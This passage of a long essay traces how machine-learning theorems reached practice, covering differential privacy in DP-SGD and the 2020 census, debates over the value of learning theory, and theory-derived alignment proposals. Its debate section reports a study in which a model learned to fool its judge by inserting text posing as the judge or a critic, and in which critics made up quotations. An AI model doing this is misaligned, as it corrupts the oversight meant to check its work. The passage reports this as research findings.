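Training can take thousands of steps, so the method used to add up the privacy loss matters a great deal. Each example is absent from most batches, which reduces the loss per step. Abadi and colleagues introduced a "moments accountant", which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of just a bound on it. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, it gives a total of 1.26, while the earlier composition theorem gives 9.34 for the same model and noise. The total also depends strongly on the noise level. In *Less is More* (2023), 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 images have a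 privacy loss of 2.7 with σ = 1.1 and 20.7 with σ = 0.5.

Abadi and colleagues reached 97 percent accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 73 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of images of ten kinds of object, with a privacy loss of 8 and a δ of one in 100,000. Their MNIST network reached about 98 percent without privacy and 90 percent with a privacy loss of 0.5. For CIFAR-10, they first trained part of the network on a similar data set that they treated as public.

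A privacy loss of 8 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 3,000. Later work has raised accuracy more than it has lowered the privacy loss. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists the best DP-SGD results on CIFAR-10 without extra data as 81.4 percent accuracy at a loss of 8 and 56.4 percent at a loss of 1. Its own method reaches 83 percent at a loss of 1, but protects the images and not their labels.

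DP-SGD loses accuracy mostly because the networks are large. With a million weights and σ = C = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000, while the sum of 600 clipped gradients has a length of at most 600. Larger batches help but increase q. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that DP-SGD lowered accuracy most for underrepresented groups. This is hard to avoid, since a model that barely responds to any single example will also learn little from a few similar ones.

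### Language models

For years, developers who wanted a private language model usually started from an ordinary one and applied differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on sensitive data. *VaultGemma* (2025) argues that this can create a false sense of security, because the original training data remain exposed. Google trained the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma model with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. The model's privacy loss is at most 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion.

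VaultGemma's developers acknowledge that it is still less capable than ordinary models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of factual claims in models' answers that were correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43 percent, against 52 percent for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 28 percent for GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. On science topics, VaultGemma and GPT-2 both averaged about 39 percent, and Gemma 3 averaged 50 percent. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than differential privacy, since Gemma 3 is a later design than the Gemma 2 series, whose data VaultGemma used.

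### The reconstruction attack on the 2010 census

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify any respondent. For the 2010 census, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanged the records of some households between small areas. It then published billions of totals that looked exact.

Such totals can reveal information about individuals even when each one looks harmless. Suppose a block has three residents, a man and two women. The published tables give an average age of 40, a median age of 35 and an average age for the women of 30. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 60, so the man is 60. He is the oldest, so the median is the older woman's age, 35, and the other woman is 25.

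Bureau researchers did this by computer for the whole country, reconstructing a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of about 309 million people. They then matched the records to commercial databases with names. By the Bureau's count, 52 million of the matches were correct. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau decided in 2017 that older methods would not be enough. It formally announced that it would use differential privacy in December 2018.

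### The TopDown algorithm

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes the system the Bureau built for the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts. TopDown first counts the people in every combination of voting age, ethnicity, race and type of residence, for the nation and for each smaller area down to the block. It then adds random whole numbers to these counts and to sums of them.

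The noisy counts are private, but some are negative, and the counts for a state's counties no longer add up to the state's count. A post-processing step therefore searches for non-negative whole numbers that are as close as possible to the noisy counts. It starts with the nation and works down to smaller areas, making the counts within each area add up to the total already fixed for that area. Finally, it turns the results into artificial individual records that the Bureau's existing software can tabulate.

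Post-processing uses only the noisy counts, so it does not add to the privacy loss, but it can bias the results. Suppose a tract has 100 members of a group, all in one block, and 20 other blocks with none. If the noise adds 2 to ten of the empty blocks and subtracts 2 from the other ten, raising the negative counts to zero makes the total 20 too high. The closest set of nonnegative counts that adds up to 100 moves about two people from the full block to ten of the empty ones, before rounding. Post-processing thus tends to lower the counts of concentrated groups and raise those of scattered ones.

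The Bureau published state populations and the number of housing units in each block without noise, so its privacy guarantee covers only what these figures do not already reveal. *Census TopDown* (2022) calls the overall privacy guarantees of this system, which combines exact and noisy figures, "poorly understood".

### A privacy loss of 19.61

The theorem holds for any ε, so the Census Bureau had to choose one. According to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), a policy committee at the Bureau set the total. In June 2021 the committee chose an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, made up of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing, with a δ of one in ten billion.

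At ε = 19.61, the published data can shift an attacker's odds about one person by a factor of up to e^19.61, or about 330 million. An attacker who began with a one-in-a-million guess could in principle end up 99.7 percent sure. This is an upper limit for an attacker who knows every other record. A real attacker would learn less, but the mathematics doesn't establish how much less. Because a limit this high offers little reassurance by itself, the case for TopDown's protection depends partly on experiments with known attacks.

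### Critics and replies

Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, and his colleague David Van Riper questioned whether the threat had been real. In 2022 they pointed out that the Bureau had not checked how many of its reconstructed records would have matched by chance, and compared this to a clinical trial without a control group. In their simulation, randomly generated people matched often enough to account for most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

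The Bureau's researchers, led by its former chief scientist John Abowd, replied in a 2023 paper. They showed that an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect in 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people. Within those blocks, they inferred race and ethnicity for 3.4 million people who differed from their neighbors, and were right 95 percent of the time, far above what statistical guessing achieves. This answers the objection about chance for the people most at risk, although they number far fewer than the original 52 million.

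Other critics accepted that there was a privacy threat but doubted that the protected data were accurate. Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested a trial version from April 2021 with a privacy loss of 12.2. They found that it undercounted precincts that were mixed by race or party, and they attributed this to post-processing. The Bureau then raised the privacy loss to 19.61 and adjusted the algorithm. *Census TopDown* found evidence in reconstructed Texas data that mapmakers could still draw balanced districts. In 2024 the Kenny group concluded that the final data were about as accurate as swapping would have made them, with larger relative errors in small places.

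Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method. A federal court declined to block it, and the state later dropped the case.

### Courts, Congress and the Bureau in 2025 and 2026

The dispute returned in October 2025, when Senator Jim Banks of Indiana claimed that the privacy formula had given Democrats extra House seats. The Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine seats. Ruggles, who had been one of the method's main critics, told Talking Points Memo, in *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*, that the formula could not possibly have affected those totals.

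Florida Republicans had sued on similar grounds a month earlier. In February 2026 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in its *Opinion & Order* (2026), dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had sued more than four years after the Bureau released the data. They filed a new complaint, which the court dismissed in July, mainly because they lacked standing. Neither dismissal decided whether differential privacy is lawful. The plaintiffs' appeal, set out in the University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), focuses on a different technique, which fills in missing households by statistical inference. The Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) lists the appeal for the justices' conference of 13 November 2026.

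The Trump administration settled the practical question without the courts. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise infusion in "any statistical product". They may publish less detailed figures, which the order calls coarsening, or withhold figures as a last resort. A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, Michigan Public, 2026).

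The ban also covers swapping and artificial records (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026), so the Bureau cannot go back to its 2010 method. Products already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey, by 2029.

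Dinur and Nissim's theorem still applies to coarse totals if they are exact, so the Bureau has to publish fewer of them to get the same protection. In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Abowd said that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most mapmakers would probably find the 2030 redistricting data unusable. Bureau officials conceded in August that they would not be able to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The first 2025 results of the American Community Survey came out at the end of October, six weeks later than usual.

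Congress could pass a law overturning the order, or it could attach a condition to the Bureau's funding, which a president would find harder to veto. Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover*, published before the November 2026 elections, described these options but mentioned no measure that had been enacted.

### Why the guarantee survives deployment

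No one in these disputes found a mistake in the proof. The guarantee carried over to working systems better than a regret bound or TRPO's improvement theorem did, mainly because of where its randomness comes from. A PAC bound depends on how the world generates examples, whereas in differential privacy the only random numbers are those the program draws, as in inverse propensity scoring. The engineer chooses their distribution.

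The theorem also holds for every database, even one that an adversary has filled with strange records. When the proof needs a limit, such as on the length of a gradient, the program enforces it. AdaGrad's guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks because their losses are non-convex. DP-SGD's theorem holds whatever the shape of the loss, because it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, so engineers have to measure accuracy.

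Anyone who trains a model with differential privacy has to decide what counts as one record. VaultGemma's privacy-loss limit of ε = 2 applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If ten sequences mention the same woman, the limit for her is 20. A fact repeated across thousands of web pages has almost no protection.

Finally, outsiders can test a claim of differential privacy. Suppose a developer claims a privacy loss of 1, with a negligible δ. An auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it, then uses a statistical test to guess which models saw the record. If the claim is true, the auditor should guess "yes" at most about 2.7 times as often for the first group as for the second. If the auditor guesses "yes" for 400 models that saw the record and 10 that did not, the ratio is 40, which suggests a loss of about 3.7, and the claim is almost certainly false. A ratio below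 2.7 would be weaker evidence that the claim is true, since a better test might still reveal a larger loss.

### Errors that audits have found

A privacy proof does not apply to a program that departs from the proof's assumptions. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the usual way of generating noise on a computer leaks information, because rounding makes some outputs possible with one database and impossible with another. In his example, an attacker could recover an entire database this way. The Census Bureau's whole-number noise avoids this problem.

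In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited the published code for a variant of DP-SGD that claimed a privacy loss of 0.21. They trained many thousands of models and found that the true loss was at least 2.79.

Some errors come from the privacy accounting, which assumes that DP-SGD picks each batch independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the data once per pass and go through it in order, because this is faster. In 2024, Lynn Chua and colleagues at Google showed that the true privacy loss with shuffling can be much higher than the reported figure. VaultGemma's developers used random batches.

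Apple used differential privacy to collect statistics on emoji and new words from its customers' computers. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that the privacy loss was only 1 or 2 for each item sent but could reach 16 in a day. The limit reset every day, so the total could reach 480 in a 30-day month.

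## What the nine cases share and where they differ

Differential privacy is the least typical of the nine cases, because its theorem normally still holds for the systems in use. In the table, the key theorem is the proof people usually cite for a method. Wide use begins when many groups adopt the method or a large organization starts to rely on it.

| Case | Key theorem | Wide use | Which came first | What engineers changed or dropped | Role of the theory |
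|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | 1966 | Mid-1990s | Algorithm (1964) | Added kernels and slack, chose C by testing | Justification |
| Boosting | 1990 | 2001 for faces, by 2015 for tables | Theorem | Other losses, only a fraction of each tree | Inspiration; guarantee for AdaBoost's training error |
| Adaptive optimizers | 2010 | By 2013 for ads, then neural networks | Theorem | Fading average instead of a sum, non-convex losses | Inspiration; near-guarantee for ads |
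| Tree search | 2002 | 2006–07 in Go programs | Theorem | A different bonus, weighted by a network | Inspiration |
| Thompson sampling | 2011–12 | 2010s | Algorithm (1933) | Narrower posterior, updates in batches | Justification |
| Contextual bandits | 1952 (IPS) | 2016 at MSN | Theorem | Tuned the bonus, often used epsilon-greedy | Guarantee for IPS; justification for LinUCB |
| Exploration bonuses | 2008 | From 2016, in research only | Algorithm (1990) | Estimated counts, much smaller bonus | Inspiration |
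| KL-regularized policies | 2002 | From 2017 | Theorem | Larger steps, clipping instead of a penalty | Inspiration |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | By 2017 at Apple, 2021 for the census | Theorem | Chose a high ε, sometimes shuffled batches | Guarantee |

### Disputed entries

Whether theory or the algorithm came first for support vector machines depends on which version is meant. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had an algorithm for separating two classes in 1964, two years before Chervonenkis bounded the error, so the table puts the algorithm first. Huggins puts theory first, which is defensible for the version with kernels, since by 1992 the bound gave a reason to think that millions of features need not cause overfitting. He also thinks one could argue that support vector machines and AdaBoost alone justify the existence of learning theory.

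In tree search, the theorem came first, but Rémi Coulom built a similar program the same year with a formula he designed by hand. The theorem may have made little difference to whether Go programs adopted tree search. Exploration bonuses barely qualify as a success. Researchers took them up because of one very hard Atari game, and a stricter comparison in 2020 found little gain on other games.

Three cases have two entries in the last column because theory played different roles in different systems. AdaGrad's regret bound nearly applies to an ad system but not to a neural network, and AdaBoost's bound on training error does not extend to XGBoost. For contextual bandits, theory provides a guarantee for policy evaluation and a justification for LinUCB's exploration.

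### Constants, adoption dates and repaired proofs

Engineers usually kept the form of a rule from theory and discarded its constants. In MoGo, Yahoo's algorithm, the Atari bonus and TRPO, they were less cautious than the theorems called for, because most real problems are easier than the worst case.

The pattern has exceptions. XGBoost's users became more cautious by adding only a fraction of each tree instead of taking the step that reduces the loss most. AlphaZero's designers changed the form of the exploration bonus as well as its size. In differential privacy, nobody can reduce the noise without weakening the guarantee.

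Adoption depended more on demand than on proofs. Thompson sampling spread when websites had millions of visitors and mistakes did little harm, and XGBoost spread through Kaggle competitions. Go programmers adopted UCT within a year because they had no good way to evaluate positions. The time from theorem to wide use ranges from about three years for AdaGrad's step sizes in Google's ads to more than sixty for inverse propensity scoring, so it is a poor guide to how long it takes to turn a theorem into a working system.

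A lack of demand does not explain every delay. Support vector machines were delayed by a missing idea, since the dual form and kernels were both in print by 1974 but almost twenty years passed before anyone combined them. With differential privacy, theory helped create the demand, since Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction theorem came years before the Census Bureau tried a reconstruction attack on its own tables.

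Several proofs turned out to be wrong after the algorithms had spread. Theorists repaired the margin argument for support vector machines in 1998, showed in 2018 that Adam's theorem was false, and repaired the theorem for tree search in 2019. Engineers went on using all three algorithms. Most of them did not switch from Adam to AMSGrad after the counterexample, which suggests they had not relied on Adam's theorem. Errors matter much more where people depend on the conclusion. When auditors found that one program's privacy loss was far higher than claimed, the program lost its main selling point, although it trained models exactly as before.

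### The argument over what theory is for

John Langford, who worked on both LinUCB and MSN's system, described much of this in his blog post *Use of Learning Theory*, from around 2009. He had met people who thought theory was only good for getting papers published, and had seen many papers in which the algorithm clearly came first and the proof was an afterthought. He still found theory useful. The most direct applications can fail because worst-case bounds tend to be loose, but theory can make an algorithm roughly right and leave the details to tuning. An algorithm designed with theory in mind may also need less tuning, which helps users who are not experts.

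Langford thought theory was most useful in its crudest forms, such as deciding whether a problem requires exploration or has few examples for its number of features. The engineers of MSN's home page, for example, knew from bandit theory that they had to randomize and record the probabilities, but they used simple epsilon-greedy instead of the theoretically optimal algorithm they had.

*A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) illustrates how loose the bounds are with a program that learns a decision tree with up to ten levels of questions about 100 yes-or-no features. Such a tree has at most 1,023 questions and 1,024 answers, so there are at most 100^1023 × 2^1024 trees. The natural logarithm of that number is about 5,400, so the PAC formula for finite classes requires about half a million examples for 1 percent error with 99 percent confidence. According to Domingos,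 a small fraction of this is enough in practice.

He adds that people often misread such a bound. It limits the chance that a bad rule will fit all the examples, but it does not mean that a rule that fits them is probably good. If every rule in the class is bad, the learner will usually find none that fits, but any it does find must be bad.

Domingos concludes that guarantees are poor criteria for practical decisions but useful for gaining understanding and designing new algorithms. He also warns that a method with a theory behind it can work well for other reasons. PPO is an example, since most of its lead over TRPO came from implementation details unrelated to limiting the size of its steps.

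Leo Breiman, who began his career as a probability theorist, was harsher. In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (1995), he complained about the growing emphasis on mathematics at a leading machine learning conference. He thought that theory was not critical to the field's development and that few theories had been useful. AdaBoost and the soft margin appeared that same year, and at least one of them soon belonged among the useful results of theory. By 1999 Breiman was working on the theory of boosting himself, although his best-known result there was an experimental finding that the margin theory failed to predict.

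*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) discusses theorems that serve as decoration. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without explaining how they are connected. Their main example is the Adam paper, which offered a theorem about convex losses in support of an optimizer for non-convex ones. They also criticize their own work. Steinhardt once added a discussion of Markov chains that had little to do with his algorithm, and when Lipton was a student, a more senior researcher told him that his paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth.

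These complaints weaken some justifications more than others. The 1966 bound gave engineers a reason to try a feature space they would otherwise have avoided. By contrast, it is hard to name anything people did differently because of Adam's theorem.

In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won an award at the same conference for an older paper on making kernel methods faster. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy", meaning that it relied more and more on tricks that worked but nobody understood. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a teacher of cryptography, notes that alchemists also made useful discoveries and describes early cryptography as alchemy too. Cryptography later became a field of definitions and proofs, and differential privacy adopted cryptography's standard of proof.

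Yann LeCun, whose group had developed the LeNet networks for reading digits, rejected the comparison in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that theory nearly always comes after engineering, as optics came after the telescope and thermodynamics after the steam engine. He also thought it was dangerous to insist on guarantees. In his account, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favor of "provable" convex methods because the networks had no proof of convergence.

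On LeCun's account, theory's success with support vector machines held back a better method, neural networks. This is plausible but incomplete. In 1995, a support vector machine with no built-in knowledge of images made slightly fewer errors than LeNet1 on postal digits, so researchers had experimental evidence for the method as well as a proof. Neural networks also needed larger data sets and faster processors than most groups had at the time.

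Theorists have become more modest since then. Matus Telgarsky of New York University, in his 2024 slides *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory*, advises colleagues who want to design algorithms to accept that they are unlikely to combine mathematics with practical consequences. He lists his own 2017 error bound for neural networks among examples of "glacial progress". The bound is still loose and assumes independent examples from one distribution, an assumption that never holds for language models.

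### The missing failures

In six of the nine cases, the theorem came before the algorithm. This does not refute LeCun, because the nine cases are limited to those where a theorem and a successful algorithm both exist. The pattern is very different for the standard parts of modern neural networks. Researchers arrived at dropout, the ReLU function, batch normalization and the transformer mainly by experiment, and none of them came from a learning theorem. Dropout switches off random units during training, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, batch normalization rescales the signals between layers, and the transformer is the design behind today's language models.

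Explanations for these methods often came later or turned out to be doubtful. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the dropout paper for keeping its speculative comparison with sexual reproduction in a section labeled as motivation. The batch normalization paper instead presented a vaguely defined explanation as if it were established. Other papers repeated it as fact, and later work suggested it may be wrong.

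The pattern has continued. Telgarsky points out that LoRA, an efficient way of fine-tuning large models, was introduced without any theory, although theorists were among its inventors. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that theory plays little part in the daily practice of training neural networks. The exceptions they list include scaling laws, rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones, and some optimizers. They expect more from a theory that predicts average behavior, as physics does, than from worst-case bounds.

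Theory can also fail to reach practice. A 2026 blog post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes how researchers around 2015 hoped to find a measure of complexity by which large neural networks would count as simple. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels, and one network memorized the labels of 95 percent of its ImageNet training images. The same networks, trained the same way on correct labels, did well on new images. A measure that depends only on the network and the training method gives the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain why only the networks trained on correct labels do well on new images. The post notes that no single paper kills a field, but bounds based on such measures did not become a tool for engineers.

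Nobody has a full count of such failures, and one would be hard to make because some theory is useful without leading to a product. Huggins's example is proofs that certain classes of rules are too hard to learn, which save people from trying. The count would also depend on its date, since one made in 1990 would have included both the generalized portrait and Thompson's rule as failures.

We cannot estimate from the nine cases how often a theorem leads to a useful algorithm without also counting the theorems that did not. *To theory or not to theory* (2008), a blog post, quotes Breiman's estimate that more than 99 percent of published papers are "useless exercises". If one paper in a hundred is useful, nine useful papers would require only about 900 in total, fewer than a large machine learning conference now publishes every year. The nine cases are therefore compatible with Breiman's estimate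 and with much more optimistic ones.

Comparisons within the cases are less affected by this problem, because each case was chosen for a whole family of algorithms, not one version. Within these families, closeness to a theorem was a poor guide to performance. UCB1 performed worse than a variant without a proof, AMSGrad never replaced Adam, and arc-gv, which maximizes the smallest margin, did worse than AdaBoost. But Grill and colleagues improved on AlphaZero's search by computing exactly the policy that their theorem had identified, and a confidence-bound method came first in Langford's large comparison of contextual bandits.

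The conditions under which a guarantee survives are easier to establish than how often theorems succeed, because they follow from what each proof assumes. Differential privacy's theorem holds because the program itself can make the assumptions true. The same nearly applies to Google's ad system, where engineers can choose a convex loss and keep the weights within fixed limits. Most of the bounds that engineers had to stop relying on assume something the program cannot ensure, such as visitors whose tastes stay the same or exact knowledge of how good each action is.

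## Alignment designs derived from theorems and how far each has reached practice

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend. Developers already use the KL penalty partly for alignment, to keep a language model from exploiting a faulty reward. Other researchers first define what a safe or honest system would do, then prove that a certain design would do it, and then ask how to build it. Most of their results so far are proofs and small experiments.

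### Infra-Bayesianism

In her learning-theoretic agenda, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy aims to develop a general theory of agents that learn and plan, reasoning that nobody can reliably align an agent without understanding how it works.

One obstacle is that most learning theorems assume the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. The formula for the parcel depot, for example, requires the machine's hidden rule to be a conjunction. An agent in the real world cannot have the whole truth among its hypotheses, because the world contains the agent itself, as well as people and programs at least as complex. If two agents each try to model the other exactly, each has to model the other's model of itself, and so on forever.

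In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, a hypothesis can be incomplete: a set of probability distributions, with no assumption about which is right. The agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 payouts per round.

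*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. In the main test, the agent chooses between two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also occasionally costs the player 1,000 (about once in 100 plays, judging by the regret figures). Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and plans for the worse case.

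| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling that expects 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. Each play of the worse machine loses 0.4, so the agent played that machine 99 times.

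The Bayesian agent's prior also had to be very wrong to cause this much harm. The better machine gains 0.4 per play in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that knows which machine usually pays more will therefore avoid that machine once it puts the chance of a risky world above 4 percent.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1. Taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. All the tests involved single decisions without changing states, and the agents' regret still grows in proportion to time.

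### Robust bandits

Learning with incomplete hypotheses also has to be computationally feasible. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, studied a bandit problem in which each hypothesis gives only a set of possible outcome distributions for each option. In every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set. Regret here compares the learner with the best reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, which is a much easier standard to meet than ordinary regret. For the two slot machines, that guaranteed reward is 0.4 per round, even if the adversary lets the first machine pay 0.7 throughout.

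Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a version in which options and outcomes are points in balls, connected by linear equations. Its regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms, which is the best possible rate. They credit OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with improving their earlier bound of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

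Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so the changed versions probably have no fast solution method. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to any number of dimensions. This hard case arises naturally because the probability distributions over a finite list of results form a simplex.

### Irreversible actions

In Aryal and colleagues' test, an agent that loses 1,000 can keep playing. Other mistakes, which researchers call traps, are permanent. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons without knowing which is which. One gives a reward of 1 in every later round, the other gives −1, and the choice cannot be undone. If the agent presses the left button with probability p, its expected regret after T rounds is 2pT if the left button is the bad one and 2(1 − p)T if the right one is. At least one of these is T or more, so no algorithm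 can have low regret in both cases. Planning for the worst case does not help, because both buttons have the same worst case.

Ordinary regret bounds for Markov decision processes assume that the agent can always recover or that it is regularly reset. The PAC-MDP definition measures the agent's performance only from its current state. Neither standard accounts for irreversible mistakes, which matter most for a system that could do permanent damage.

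In 2019 Kosoy proved a regret bound for environments with traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't undo, by letting the agent hand some decisions to an advisor who avoids the traps. The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling with a rule for when to hand over a decision. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Coding agents that ask for permission before deleting files work in a loosely similar way but have no regret bound.

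### The theory of debate

Debate is a proposal for getting reliable judgments from people about answers too complicated for them to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two AI agents in a zero-sum game in which they argue about a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" bases its argument on an analogy with complexity theory. A polynomial-time judge can directly check answers that have short proofs, which covers the problems in NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

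Suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win within ten turns in a game with 20 options per turn. The game can go about ten trillion ways, far too many for the judge to examine. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge has to check only the one game they play. If White can force a win, a perfect player will win as White whatever Black does.

In an early test by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that recognized handwritten digits from a few pixels. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

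The debate theorem assumes perfect play. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) points out that it also needs a correct and unbiased judge. Perfect play became the more pressing problem in 2020, when Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments" that had come up in debates between people. In these arguments, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims so hard that neither side can find the false one, even if both know there is one.

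*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If the prover has hidden an error so well that she can't find it either, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computing power as she does.

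An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. If a correct argument needs 100 independent subclaims to be true and the estimator puts each at 99 percent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37 percent. The protocol rejects such arguments because it cannot distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

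### Debate between language models

A theorem about the best strategies helps only if training finds them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. That argument relies on training to move both debaters towards an equilibrium in which they are honest.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging the solutions. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to write critiques and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

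The baseline model learned to deceive the judge. By 30 percent through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, while a model trained with an answer key reached 77.3 percent. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks with no answer key, nobody can tell when to stop training.

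The critics did not become honest, however. In preliminary runs they won almost every time by writing long critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. Even critics instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick, because only rejections earned them a reward. Against a weaker judge, critics made up quotations. The 2018 theorem does not cover this game, because the judge ruled on the whole solution instead of following one disputed step to the end. The theorem inspired the training method, but the evidence for the method comes from the experiment.

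Tests of debate without training have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with letting the model that wrote the answer defend it alone, and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

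Rebuttals after the first critique had no measurable effect in these tests. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only when they had weakened the judge. The long exchanges that make debate powerful in theory have therefore mattered little so far, perhaps because these judges can still follow most of the material unaided.

People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and tests of language models as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent. Both changes are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

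### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action, which is dangerous if the score is badly wrong for some unusual action. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those a human worker might take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

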